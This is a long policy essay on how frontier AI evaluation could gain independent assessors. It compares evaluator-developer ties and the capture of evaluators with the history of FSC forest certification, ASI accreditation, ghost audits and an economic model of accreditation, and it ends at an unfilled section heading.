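# How AI Evaluation Can Gain Independent Assessors When the First Ones Depend on Developers and Standard Setters

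## What makes an assessor independent, and why the first ones rarely are

AI evaluation is the testing of AI models, and of the companies that build them, for dangerous abilities, unreliable behaviour and weak safeguards. The companies, known in the field as developers, do much of this testing themselves. They also profit when a model passes, so governments, customers and many researchers want outsiders to check the results. An assessor is any outside body or person that does such checking, either by holding a company to a written standard or by testing its claims. Assessors of AI usually go by the name of evaluators. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims still rest entirely on the companies' own tests or on assessors whom the companies have picked. ("Entirely" goes a little too far, since government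 institutes test models too.)

Voluntary sustainability certification schemes also had to find inspectors whom outsiders would trust when few people knew the work. Since the 1990s, private bodies have sent inspectors into forests, fisheries and farms, and producers that pass may put a label on their products.

### The four roles

A full system of assessment has four parties: a standard setter, an accreditation body, an assessor and the company being assessed. The standard setter writes the rules, and the assessor examines the company. The accreditation body establishes that the assessor is competent and impartial, keeps checking that it is, and can suspend or remove it.

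In forestry, the standard setter is the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). It writes the standards for managing forests and tracking wood through the supply chain, and the procedures for assessments, but it doesn't issue certificates. A company that wants one applies to a certifier, an assessor that audits on site and decides whether the forest meets the standard. The certifier needs accreditation from Assurance Services International (ASI), so it signs a contract with ASI and pays it fees. ASI can suspend a certifier that falls short, as FSC's *Certification system* explains. Both FSC and ASI undergo regular audits against the requirements of the ISEAL Alliance, a membership body for sustainability standards.

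AI has a similar chain, though for a narrower purpose. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage their AI work. National accreditation bodies then accredit certifiers to apply it. In March 2026 the British certifier BSI (2026) announced that it held accreditation from three of them: ANAB in North America, UKAS in the United Kingdom and RvA in the Netherlands. One assessed company, Amazon Web Services, announced accredited certification for four of its AI services in November 2024 and passed its first follow-up audit a year later with no findings.

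A certificate of this kind covers management, not whether a particular model could help an amateur make a pathogen. Evaluators of frontier models (the most capable ones) address that question. According to its *Governance* page, the nonprofit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Evaluators therefore wrote their own standard, and no accreditation body oversees how they apply it.

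| Role | Forest certification | AI management systems | Frontier model evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard setter | FSC | ISO and IEC | AI Evaluator Forum, among others |
| Accreditation body | ASI | ANAB, UKAS, RvA | None yet |
| Assessor | Certifiers | Certifiers such as BSI | Evaluators such as Transluce |
| Assessed company | Forest managers and wood processors | AI providers such as AWS | Frontier developers |

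*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article in Fortune, is headed "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is fair, even though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if accreditation became the norm.

### Four kinds of dependence

FSC US's *Become certified* describes certifiers as independent of both FSC and the companies they audit. They are independent in ownership, but a certifier usually earns its fee from the company it audits and cannot work in the system without approval from FSC's accreditation body. Because an assessor can be independent in one respect and dependent in another, it helps to consider each tie separately.

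Money is the most familiar threat to an assessor's independence. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that investigates multinationals, describes in *The illusion of assurance* how the owner of a Brazilian dam dismissed two certifiers after they refused to certify it on safety grounds. The dam collapsed in 2019 and killed more than 270 people. At that stage the owner only needed to be free to look for another certifier, and nobody had to pay for a false certificate. Certification schemes can have the same weakness. Edwards and Veale (2018) point out in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that a scheme has to make money to survive and can get it only from its members' fees.

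An evaluator's staff may have personal and career ties to a developer, such as a sibling at the company, old shares, former colleagues or the hope of a job. These ties need not appear in the evaluator's accounts. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that such ties, along with shared funders, are found across much of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve-member network.

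Access matters more in AI than in most fields. If a developer shuts out an evaluator, the evaluator can still test the public product, but it loses access to the internal models, the logs and the staff who could explain them. In 2024, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* said that the nonprofit evaluator's future as an auditor would depend partly on whether developers were keen to work with it and give it the necessary access.

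The last kind of dependence is reliance on a standard setter for authority, methods or accreditation. An early presentation by Sandom, *What is FSC and how does it work*, describes FSC as the accreditation organisation, so at the time one body both wrote the rules and accredited the certifiers who applied them. A certifier accredited by the body that writes the rules has a clear reason not to criticise them. In AI the reliance is more often on methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, set out its members' practices for outside assessment in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, observe that the companies that create and sell AI are also key players in designing and promoting the evaluations. An evaluator that takes no money from developers could therefore still adopt their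 choice of what to measure.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside developers, would bar developers from owning or governing the evaluator, having other significant business with it, or making any reward depend on its findings. It also calls for the evaluator to have full editorial control and for the disclosure and mitigation of conflicts of interest, which are ties that could bias a judgement, whether or not they do. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (October 2026) describes a planned scoring system under which evaluators should be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Evaluators that meet either set of conditions still depend on developers for access. Cutting one tie can also strengthen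 another. An evaluator that turns down developers' fees has to rely more on its donors, and its access may be at the developer's discretion, whereas a paid contract would have given it a right to it.

### Capture

Capture occurs when an assessor, an accreditation body or a standard setter gradually comes to favour the interests of those it exists to check. The term comes from the study of government regulators.

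In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a hypothetical evaluator whose family and financial ties compromise his independence. The man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to match what he gave up. He worries that he will lose the job and any later invitation to evaluate unless his report is glowing, and he writes a favourable report.

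In a bribe, both sides knowingly exchange a particular benefit for a particular finding. The sister attached no condition to her offer, so this is not bribery, at least as the story is told. Capture can also work through decisions too small to look corrupt, such as whether an ambiguous transcript counts as deception, how long to wait for logs that the company has not sent, or whether the summary should read "low risk" or "risk not ruled out". The evaluator may sincerely believe that each decision is right.

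Capture is also different from an honestly shared outlook. Someone who spent five years at a developer may agree with its staff about which dangers matter most because the evidence persuaded them all. If the company's interest were reversed while the evidence stayed the same, only a captured assessor would change their finding. Nobody can run that experiment in practice, and a single favourable report looks the same in both cases. A long record of reports, including some damaging to the company, is probably the nearest substitute, but new evaluators don't have one.

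The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A ban on pay that depends on the findings addresses the crude exchange of money for favourable results. Addressing capture requires changes to who pays assessors, who chooses them and where they may work afterwards. Those changes do nothing about a shared outlook, since the assessor is already sincere and unbought, but a second assessor with different training helps. Similarly, one condition in the forum's letter is that developers should embed several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree.

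Bak-Coleman goes further than the invented case and calls evaluations under AEF-1 "clearly captured". The ties he describes establish conflicts of interest, but showing capture also requires evidence that those ties distorted the findings. His story stipulates the distortion, whereas outsiders can seldom get such evidence about real evaluations. When the underlying material is secret, the lack of evidence is only weak reassurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

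### The bootstrapping problem

Strict rules against recent employment, shareholdings and shared donors can leave too few qualified assessors. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 people can carry out a certain kind of frontier evaluation. If 120 of them worked for a developer in the past two years, a two-year cooling-off period (a fixed gap between working for a company and assessing it) excludes them all. Rules on shares and donors exclude another 40, which leaves 40 people. Five developers that each need two separate teams of six would require 60.

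A larger pool of assessors would solve this, but the pool grows only if someone trains new assessors and someone pays for their work. In a new field, both the training and the money come at first largely from the companies under assessment, because they have the systems people learn on and are the customers. The problem is therefore circular, since strict rules need a large pool of assessors but exclude those who entered the field through developers.

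Evidence for parts of the circle is easy to find in 2026. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff the verification bodies that a Massachusetts proposal would require, and that training them may take longer than many realise. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes a common fund that the Frontier Model Forum would start and developers would pay into. The European Commission also seems to have had few experts to choose from when it sought advice on its scoring system. It selected 20 organisations, partly for their experience in evaluating these models, and experts from 19 of them attended a workshop in July 2026, where they commented on the criteria for financial and managerial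 independence. Some of those organisations may later be scored under the criteria they discussed.

Lax accreditation rules would not solve the problem either. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, warns of a race to the bottom, in which low-quality certificates spread and damage trust in the sound ones. The paper recommends a bar for accreditation low enough to let new firms in and high enough to secure competence and impartiality, but does not say where that bar is. The right level presumably changes as the pool of assessors grows, so the timetable for tightening the rules matters as much as the rules themselves.

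### Why sustainability certification is a useful comparison

Kira Matus and Michael Veale argue for this comparison in *Certification systems for machine learning* (2022). They think networking standards, such as those of the engineering body IEEE, are the wrong model for AI standards, although many people who work on AI standards use them as one. A networking standard largely enforces itself, because a device that ignores it cannot join the network. Machine learning is also digital but has no such mechanism, so a model whose makers gathered the data improperly runs just as well as any other.

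Machine learning systems, like timber and coffee, have credence properties, which are qualities that buyers cannot check even after using the product. A buyer cannot tell by looking at a plank whether it came from a well-managed forest. For AI, Matus and Veale give the examples of how a developer collected its data and how much carbon training emitted. A hidden dangerous capability is another example. Matus and Veale also find that the supply chains are similar, with scattered networks of labour each creating part of the value and large inequalities between the centre and the edges. Buyers who cannot check a quality themselves have to rely on an assessor who can, so the assessor's independence becomes part of what they are buying.

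The second similarity is that private bodies in both fields built voluntary schemes while states were absent, slow or undecided. In *Governing AI through ethical standards*, Auld, Casovan and colleagues (2022) used earlier private schemes, including those for sustainability, to distinguish three routes. Companies and campaigners may set up private rules to oppose and fend off the state, to engage with it and push it towards particular rules, or to lead and inspire it with a model it could copy. They judged that AI ethics standards mostly took the "engage and push" route. The Responsible AI Institute's *RAI Institute is published in the Journal of European Public Policy!* lists the institute's own certification programme among the examples.

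Auld and colleagues argue that early standards on the engage-and-push route can gain a lasting advantage because later choices build on them. If the first evaluators and standards have close ties to developers, those ties may outlast the shortage that excused them. Auld and colleagues also name three forces that could upset an early lead: changing demands for governance, public failures that focus attention, and the adaptation of rules to particular places and sectors. They disclose that two of the four of them worked at the Responsible AI Institute, so even scholarship on the subject has drawn on people with a stake in it.

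AI evaluation has become less voluntary since 2022, which weakens one of its similarities to forestry schemes. The EU's AI Act and its code of practice now give external evaluators a role in assessing the largest models, and forestry schemes rarely have an equivalent.

### Where the two fields differ

FSC certification has thousands of certificate holders. Frontier AI has a handful of developers; the forum's letter cites public calls for embedded evaluators from the heads of five companies. A certifier that loses one forest loses a sliver of its income, whereas an evaluator that loses one developer may lose a fifth of its field. Small numbers also handicap an accreditation body. With hundreds of audits it can notice that one certifier passes nearly everybody, and with five companies there is no such pattern to find. (The one advantage is that journalists and researchers can follow every assessment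 closely.)

Secrecy makes this worse. Outsiders who doubt a forest certificate can gather their own evidence, since neighbours can walk up to a clear-cut and satellites can photograph it. With an AI evaluation, they mostly have to take the evaluator's word, because developers keep unreleased models and internal logs private, often for good security reasons, and interpreting them takes expertise even for people who have access.

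Speed is also a problem. A yearly follow-up audit, like the one AWS passed, suits a forest that grows over decades, but a developer can replace its leading model several times in a year. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and concluded that the traditional standards bodies should stick to well-established issues and leave the newest technical questions to more agile partners. Those partners are likely to be closer to the developers.

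Measurement is also less settled in AI than in forest certification. In Sandom's account, FSC's membership was divided evenly between economic, social and environmental interests, and its early standard had 10 principles and 53 criteria. People argued about them, but a certifier could read the standard and see what to look for. Abdu and Jacobs describe many AI metrics as ill-defined, and they object that policymakers treat evaluations as though these had come out of the expert consensus behind a formal standard. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) judged in an earlier statement that the science was "too nascent" for evaluations to serve as certification. According to UK AISI, an international network of government institutes completed its first best-practice guidance for evaluators only in July 2026. Loosely defined measures leave more to the evaluator's judgement, which also makes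 it easier for a captured evaluator to conceal its bias.

Finally, shoppers can look for the FSC label, and a large retailer can require it from every supplier. Roberts and Ziosi call this pressure from retailers a "New Walmart Effect" and doubt that voluntary AI certification can rely on it, because so many sectors use the same models that no single buyer has comparable power. Their interviewees reported low adoption of international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 as a partial exception. *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026), from the engineering consortium MLCommons, includes plans for a risk label based on the consortium's benchmarks. Without such a label, the demand for evaluation has to come from legislators, business customers or the developers themselves.

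## How forest certification accredited its first certifiers

FSC accredited its first four certifiers on 21 February 1996. The oldest had been certifying forests since 1990, and one former and one current member of its staff had written the drafts that the FSC standard developed from. The people who knew the work already had a stake in the rules. AI evaluation is in roughly the same position in 2026. *Some notes on the early years of FSC* (Synnott 2005) gives a first-hand account of how FSC dealt with this. Synnott was FSC's first executive director and wrote several early drafts, so he knows the details but is hardly neutral about the result.

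### Certificates before a standard

In 1987 the campaign group Friends of the Earth UK published a *Good Wood Guide* and gave a seal of approval to timber dealers it thought were helping to save rainforests. Many dealers qualified just by selling no tropical timber. The group had no criteria for judging the forests their wood came from, and it dropped the seal in 1990. Synnott concludes that a single campaigning organisation, relying on its own sources, could not reliably tell good forests from bad ones.

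An attempt to work through governments also failed. In 1989 Britain asked the International Tropical Timber Organization, the intergovernmental body for the trade, to consider a Friends of the Earth proposal for a study of timber labelling. Malaysia strongly opposed it, supported by Indonesia and Cameroon, and the British delegation removed every mention of certification from the study's objectives. Supporters of certification decided that they would have to set it up themselves.

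In October 1990 the Rainforest Alliance, a New York nonprofit, launched a programme called Smart Wood and announced that the state plantations on Java were "well-managed". Synnott counts this as the first third-party certification of forest management and says it led to "some grief afterwards". The programme's three criteria were stable watersheds, a sustained yield of timber and a positive effect on the well-being of local people. Ivan Ussach, who ran it, acknowledged that no broadly accepted standard existed. A draft from the following month left out any measure of biodiversity, on the grounds that areas free of development protect it best.

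Competitors soon followed. Green Cross Certification, later Scientific Certification Systems (SCS), drafted its system in March 1991. The Soil Association, a British organic farming charity, was discussing certification with the conservation group WWF by May, and the inspection company SGS had shown interest by July. So the assessors came first, then the standard, and then the accreditation body, which is the order AI evaluation has followed so far.

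### What the certifiers contributed to FSC

The idea of an oversight body came from Hubert Kwisthout, a timber trader at the Ecological Trading Company, who in 1990 proposed an independent international agency to monitor forests and verify sources of wood. In April 1991, WWF-UK and the retailer B&Q gave him money to develop the idea. Ussach was cautious at first, calling it worthy of consideration but saying he needed time to digest it.

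That same month, 17 people met in San Francisco to work out what such a body should do. They heard reports from the two existing certification programmes, run by the Rainforest Alliance and SCS, and discussed a charter that every certifier would have to follow. By then it was clear that the new organisation would not certify forests itself. Nobody seems to have used the word "accreditation" at the meeting. According to Synnott, the Soil Association, SCS and SGS knew that a new scheme would normally require it, but the concept was unfamiliar to people from other backgrounds. Accreditation entered FSC's documents in February 1992, in a draft charter by Richard Donovan.

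Kwisthout wrote the first version of the forest standard and Synnott the next three, which grew to 22 pages and read more like advice to foresters than a standard. Ussach, who had left the Rainforest Alliance, wrote the fifth draft in May 1992, cutting the text to seven pages of principles and criteria that an auditor could check. Donovan, who had joined the Rainforest Alliance by then, wrote the sixth in October, and at least 5,000 copies went out for comment. Synnott says the version in force in 2005 clearly derived from these two drafts.

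SCS probably had a seat on the governing body as well. The interim board that a meeting in Washington elected in March 1992 included a D. Hammell, and BuildingGreen's *Forestry Certification Oversight Body Established* (1994) quotes Debbie Hammel as SCS's director of forest certification. If they are the same person, an executive of a future applicant helped to run FSC in its formative period. (A formal board took over after the founding assembly of October 1993, well before any decision on accreditation.)

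These are conflicts of interest by any modern definition, but it is harder to argue that they made the standard weak. Consultations in 11 countries followed the sixth draft, and most of the important changes after that demanded more of forest companies. An international union federation prompted the drafters to require compliance with specific labour conventions. Indigenous peoples got their own principle because the working group could not find wording that protected both them and other local communities. A ban on genetically modified organisms was added at a 1994 meeting. The certifiers most clearly influenced the form of the text. Each requirement is checkable, which suits certifiers but is also what a standard needs.

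The certifiers also wanted FSC to oversee them. BuildingGreen found a strong consensus among them that FSC accreditation should be a basic requirement for working in the field, and the leading ones worried that FSC might enforce its criteria too loosely. "I hope that the FSC will have the muscle to take a stand," Hammel said. Their support may have been self-interested, since a certifier with a head start gains from a requirement that later entrants must meet, and loses if a careless competitor can put the same label on worse wood. It was lucky that the certifiers' commercial interest favored strict accreditation at that stage, and nothing guaranteed that it would continue to.

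### From field visits to contracts

FSC opened its office in Oaxaca, Mexico, in August 1994 with money from the Austrian government. Austria had budgeted for a mandatory label on tropical timber, but made the label voluntary after Indonesia and Malaysia protested under world trade rules. WWF-Austria persuaded the government to spend part of the money on FSC. So neither the certifiers nor the forest operations they certified funded the start of FSC's accreditation work.

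Matthew Wenban Smith started work on the accreditation programme part-time that October. Between January and March 1995 he and Synnott visited forests and plantations that SCS, SGS and the Rainforest Alliance had certified in Indonesia, Malaysia, Papua New Guinea and the United States. Visits to the Soil Association's forests in Britain came later. Wenban Smith and Synnott used the trips to evaluate the certifiers' procedures and to design the accreditation system, which was to build on their strong points and cover the weaknesses the visits exposed. FSC held a workshop on the draft accreditation manual in June and circulated the text for review.

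By August 1995 the staff had evaluated all four applicants. They had reviewed each certifier's documented procedures and certification reports and visited the great majority of the forests it had certified. Their reports to the board recommended preconditions and conditions for each certifier. (In accreditation generally, an applicant has to meet a precondition before approval and a condition by some date afterwards.) The board went over all the conditions in detail and authorised Synnott to negotiate and sign contracts on the agreed terms, but FSC could not sign anything until it became a legal entity in October. The contracts covered only natural forests, even though the Rainforest Alliance's first certificate had been for plantations. Accreditation for plantations came later.

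All four applicants passed. Nobody else had certified forests in this way, so FSC had no other practice to learn from and designed its test around its first candidates, which made it likely that they would pass. But its staff looked at far more of the certifiers' actual work than accreditation bodies usually do. The limit on scope also let FSC accept a certifier without approving everything it did. FSC could not credibly threaten to refuse an applicant, because no others were in sight and turning one down would have deprived the new system of a quarter of its certifiers.

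The process took about 13 months from the first field visits to the contracts, which came over five years after the first certificate. Some board members thought even this was too fast. Synnott writes that almost everyone had underestimated the work needed to turn FSC into an accreditation body and to make sure certifiers operated adequately.

### Voting chambers, and why the MSC did without them

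An accreditation body that belongs to the standard setter is only as independent as the standard setter, so it matters who controls FSC. The interim board wanted a foundation with no members, because its legal adviser had warned that general assemblies would be unwieldy and expensive, and because it feared that one interest group could take over a membership organisation. At the founding assembly in Toronto in 1993, many participants objected to giving a vote to anyone with a commercial interest in timber, including B&Q, whose representative sat on the interim board. Others had little confidence in a board that would choose its own successors. The board gave way, and the assembly voted by a large majority for an association of members.

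FSC guarded against a takeover by dividing its members into voting chambers, each with a fixed share of the total vote however many members it had. If 300 companies and 100 campaign groups had joined with one vote each, the companies would have held 75 percent of the vote. Under FSC's original weights, the economic chamber had 25 percent and a joint social and environmental chamber had 75 percent, so signing up another 300 companies would not have increased the industry's share. Each chamber also had separate sections for richer and poorer countries. FSC later evened out the weights and now has three chambers: social, economic and environmental.

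Fixed weights stop any one group from dominating, but can also let one block changes. According to Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at "make or break" FSC meeting*, a motion passes in theory only with consensus among the three chambers, and commentators from both industry and civil society have described the wood industry as organising to veto the most vital rule changes. Earthsight, which investigates the timber trade, is a persistent critic of FSC, but a veto is a predictable result of the design and favours whichever group is happiest with the existing rules.

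The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which sets a standard for fisheries, deliberately avoided this structure. Staff of the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand came to FSC's first general assembly in 1996 to gather material for the MSC's design. The meeting came close to "a meltdown", in Synnott's words, because the organisers were unsure how to run it and the members disagreed strongly. After seeing this, the Coopers & Lybrand staff recommended against a membership association, and the MSC's founders took their advice. An organisation without members can decide faster, but its critics have no vote and depend more on formal objections. Synnott thinks FSC would have made much less progress as a foundation, because the backing of so many different members gave it a credibility no other forestry scheme had, and their knowledge improved its decisions.

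### Moving accreditation into a separate company

For nine years FSC accredited certifiers itself, from its headquarters. By 1997 some of the national groups drafting local versions of the standard wanted to accredit the certifiers in their own countries. FSC replied that it could hand over such powers only to offices with secure funding, enough trained staff and a good working relationship with headquarters.

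According to FSC's *Our History*, FSC moved its accreditation work into a new company in 2005. The company, now known as ASI, was then called Accreditation Services International. *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification* (Isman, 2024) reports that FSC is ASI's only shareholder but delegated "full business control" to ASI's supervisory board in 2017. FSC also owns ASI's sister company in North America, whose governance page describes a committee of outside experts that makes accreditation decisions independently.

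FSC (2026) described the rest of the relationship in an article on ASI's twentieth anniversary. Contracts set out ASI's tasks and deadlines. The two organisations developed performance indicators together, and FSC evaluates ASI against them every year. The evaluation includes how many planned assessments ASI completed, what failings it found at each certifier, how it handled complaints, how it keeps its assessors qualified, and what certifiers and other stakeholders think of it. Certifiers know better than anyone whether an ASI assessor is competent, but if their opinions affect ASI's evaluation even slightly, ASI has a reason to go easy on them.

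When the ISEAL Alliance audited ASI, it examined all of ASI's accreditation programmes and went along on a sample of its audits. It concluded that ASI conforms overall to ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies. According to ISEAL's *Assurance Services International*, ASI then hired more people to review risks and changed how it checks its assessors' competence when it takes on a new scheme. ISEAL is not fully independent, since FSC helped to found it and ASI is a member. The North American company is also audited through the Global Accreditation Corporation, which succeeded the worldwide association of accreditation bodies and is less closely tied to FSC.

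ASI checks every certifier each year through office and field audits, according to FSC's *Certification Body Accreditation*. It has also moved to a risk-based approach, with more checks where problems are more likely. FSC reports that major failings among certifiers have generally declined over the past decade, as ASI made this shift, and takes the decline as a sign of sustained improvement. That may be right, but fewer inspections would also lower the count. A shift towards the riskiest audits should, if anything, have raised the number of failings per inspection. Publishing the number of inspections alongside the number of failings would help show whether certifiers have improved.

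### Sanctions and ghost audits

ASI can suspend a certifier worldwide or only in particular regions, but a suspension does not necessarily stop all of the certifier's work. When ASI suspended the certifier BM Trada for up to six months over an unresolved finding from 2019, the company could not take on new clients but had to continue its surveillance audits of existing ones, according to FSC's notice. Isman found that ASI had suspended only two of the seven largest certifiers between 2010 and 2020. One permanently lost the right to work in Brazil after a suspension in 2011, and the other has been shut out of Russia since 2015.

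A certifier's size can make it hard to suspend. SGS once certified close to half of all FSC-certified forest area, according to Preferred by Nature, a rival certifier, so suspending it then would have disrupted half the system. When several ASI audits found failings in its FSC work, SGS itself announced a moratorium on new forest contracts. In late 2023, after residents and environmental groups complained about forestry around Gisborne in New Zealand, ASI investigated SGS's and Preferred by Nature's audits there. It issued each certifier four major non-conformities (serious breaches of the accreditation rules). The NZ Herald quoted FSC as saying that a fifth would have allowed ASI to consider suspension. Some readers will be suspicious that both certifiers fell just short of that number, but two cases are far too few to show anything, and FSC itself drew attention to how close they had come.

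The most serious recent case involves fake audits. FSC's *New public guidance from ASI on strengthening integrity in certification practices* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In a ghost audit, nobody audits the company and the certifier falsifies the paperwork. In a breeze audit, the auditor colludes with the company so that no violations come up, and writes the report to match.

FSC says ASI suspended a certifier in December 2024 after finding evidence of ghost audits, but does not name the certifier. The Italian certifier RINA announced that ASI had suspended its accreditation for FSC chain-of-custody certification, which tracks wood through the supply chain, for six months from 19 December 2024. RINA said the suspension was because external auditors in China had violated FSC requirements. The dates match, so this is probably the same case, although RINA's *FSC®* does not mention ghost audits.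 The suspension applied worldwide, but all of RINA's existing certificates remained valid.

Accreditors cannot detect a competently forged ghost audit by reading the certifier's files, the cheapest form of check, because the files will be in perfect order. In its guidance, ASI advises certifiers to compare the evidence in a report with online information and earlier audits, watch for odd patterns in when auditors submit their reports, and keep the people who check reports organisationally separate from the auditors. The guidance grew out of a 2024 study of certification in China that FSC initiated and paid for and ASI carried out.

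### How separate is ASI from FSC?

FSC owns ASI, contracts with it, grades it and pays it for projects such as the China study. Certifiers also pay ASI fees. ASI runs its own business and decides which certifiers to accredit or suspend, so FSC has given up control of individual cases but can still decide what happens to ASI. As sole shareholder, FSC could presumably also take back the business control it delegated in 2017.

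The best test of ASI's independence from FSC would be a case in which ASI was strict even though strictness clearly hurt FSC. Most of the public examples don't fit that description. In Myanmar, ASI sanctioned certifiers over labour requirements, then decided to remove the country from their accreditation, with closer monitoring for any that insisted on staying. But FSC says this tough line followed a decision by its own board in 2024. The ghost audit suspension embarrassed the whole scheme, but FSC was paying for an investigation of certification in China that same year, so it seems to have wanted strictness too. ASI may well be willing to defy FSC, but these cases don't show that it is.

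FSC's members have mostly complained of the opposite problem. At the 2022 general assembly they passed Motion 31, which required FSC to write formal rules for its relationship with ASI to protect FSC's credibility and increase transparency. FSC did not begin to develop the procedure until December 2025, more than three years later. Some members had meanwhile lost patience, and in 2025 Caroline Duhesme of ATIBT, a tropical timber association, proposed a further motion, seconded by members of the social and environmental chambers. An early English text, published by FSC (2025), described FSC as having "limited influence" over ASI's processes. The final version, FSC's *Renforcement de l'expertise, de la surveillance et de la responsabilité des auditeurs* (2025), called for FSC to take a larger part in ASI's governance, for clearer rules on the competence of ASI's own assessors and for more openness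 about suspensions. The members apparently voted it down, since FSC's *Motions Outcomes* does not list it among the motions that passed, and FSC's list of motions that never came to a vote does not include it either.

Separation more or less requires that the owner have limited influence, so the complaint is some evidence that the arrangement works. It also shows that independence and accountability can conflict. If FSC had more power over ASI's governance, its members could correct a lax accreditation body, but FSC could also restrain a strict one. Greater openness about suspensions would have avoided that trade-off, but the motion combined the two proposals.

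### Does accreditation make audits consistent?

Every FSC certifier applies the same core rules under the same accreditation body, so a forest should get much the same result from any of them. Isman tested this using the number of major violations that certifiers reported in FSC forest audits from 2015 to 2019, across regions that account for about a third of the scheme's certificates. A company has to correct major violations to keep its certificate, and the certifier must suspend the certificate if one audit finds five or more. The average was 0.6 per audit, and three-quarters of audits found none.

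Raw averages would mislead if badly run forests sought out lenient certifiers, because a lenient certifier could then report more violations than a strict one. Isman therefore adjusted for many characteristics of the forests, audits and countries, and for unobserved factors that might affect both the choice of certifier and compliance. After these adjustments, the most lenient certifier still reported only about a third as many violations as the strictest. ASI had accredited all of the certifiers, so accreditation may have kept out worse ones, but it did not eliminate this difference.

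ASI inspects some audits, either by sending an assessor along with the certifier or by visiting the forest afterwards to compare results. The study also found that these audits produced about twice as many reported violations as other audits. Isman interprets this as certifiers being more rigorous when inspected. Part of the difference could come from ASI choosing audits where it expected problems, if the study's adjustments missed some of what ASI knew.

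In 1995 FSC's staff visited most of the forests that the four applicants had certified, but twenty years later ASI was inspecting only about 3 percent of the audits in Isman's data. At that rate, certifiers would report about 60 major violations in 100 audits, fewer than two of them because of an inspection. Nearly all of the benefit of inspections therefore has to come from certifiers behaving better in audits that ASI doesn't inspect, for fear of being caught later. There are also too few inspections to rank the certifiers, and Isman notes that ASI does not regard the mistakes it finds as a reliable measure of how rigorous each one is.

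In the background to the 2025 motion, FSC's members attribute the inconsistency to generalist auditors without the relevant expertise, conflicting interpretations of the rules and uncontrolled outsourcing, especially in countries that produce tropical timber. These problems reflect poor training more than dishonesty, and a more independent accreditation body would not fix them by itself.

Isman then simulated stricter accreditation. Suspending the most lenient certifier would raise overall quality by 2.5 percent, with quality measured as the number of violations that certifiers report and companies must then correct. But almost 6 percent of participants would drop out, some because a stricter certifier would cost them more and some because changing certifiers is itself expensive. Raising the minimum level of rigour would improve total quality at first, but beyond an increase of about 250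 percent, so many forests would leave that total quality would fall below where it began. The model's predictions, which use data that a research assistant at ASI helped to collect, suggest that FSC's accreditation is looser than it should be, even allowing for the forests that would leave.

Ownership of the accreditation body matters because standard setters usually collect licence fees on certificates. They therefore bear part of the cost of a suspension, while most of the benefit goes to forests and to people who buy wood. A standard setter that owned its accreditation body and cared only about revenue would make it less strict than the public should want.

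### The theory of accreditation

Isman's final chapter uses game theory to examine when accreditation can keep a certifier honest. In the model, a certifier deals repeatedly with buyers, who only occasionally learn that a certificate was false. Each period the certifier either does a proper audit or saves the cost and sells the certificate anyway. Even a monopolist may cheat if it cares too little about the future or if exposure is unlikely enough.

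Accreditation pulls in two directions. It forces the certifier to spend part of the cost of an honest audit just to demonstrate competence, so there is less left to save by cheating. But the certifier also has to pay the accreditation body, which lowers its future profits and gives it less to lose if buyers find out. A simplified version of the argument fits on one line. The certifier stays honest if

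(1 − a) × c ≤ q × D × (p − c − f)

where c is the cost of an honest audit, a is the share of that cost that accreditation forces it to spend, p is the price of a certificate, f is the accreditation fee, q is the chance of exposure and D is the present value of one dollar of profit in every future period. The left side is the gain from cheating once, and the right side is the expected loss.

In an invented example, the price is 100, an audit costs 50, the chance of exposure is 10 percent and D is 9. Without accreditation, the certifier gains 50 by cheating and expects to lose 45, so it cheats. If accreditation forces it to spend 30 percent of the audit cost and charges a fee of 5, the gain falls to 35 and the expected loss to 40.5, so it stays honest. If a more thorough accreditation body forces it to spend half the audit cost but charges 30, the gain is 25 and the expected loss is only 18,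 so it cheats again. More demanding accreditation can backfire if certifiers have to pay for it out of thin profits, which is an argument for finding some of the money elsewhere.

Isman also finds that accreditation can prevent cheating only if buyers know enough to insist on it or if it is compulsory. FSC made it compulsory for anyone who certifies under its label, so shoppers don't need to know about ASI. Where buyers trust any accreditation, a profit-seeking accreditation body can sell worthless accreditation, and Isman concludes that accreditation bodies should not be profit-maximising companies. There is some evidence of this problem outside forestry. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral (2019), cited by Isman, found fake certificates on a large scale in China for ISO 9001, a quality management standard. Some came from accredited certifiers, mainly those accredited by private bodies without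 international recognition.

For small and developing economies, the model favours using a good foreign accreditation body over founding a national one, unless no foreign body is both good enough and close enough to be affordable. But in Isman's data, the share of companies with certificates rose in Uruguay, relative to Nicaragua, after Uruguay's own accreditation body won international recognition. Buyers may have trusted the certificates more, but Isman cautions that the comparison can't establish the cause.

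## Ties between AI evaluators and developers, and the rules for managing them

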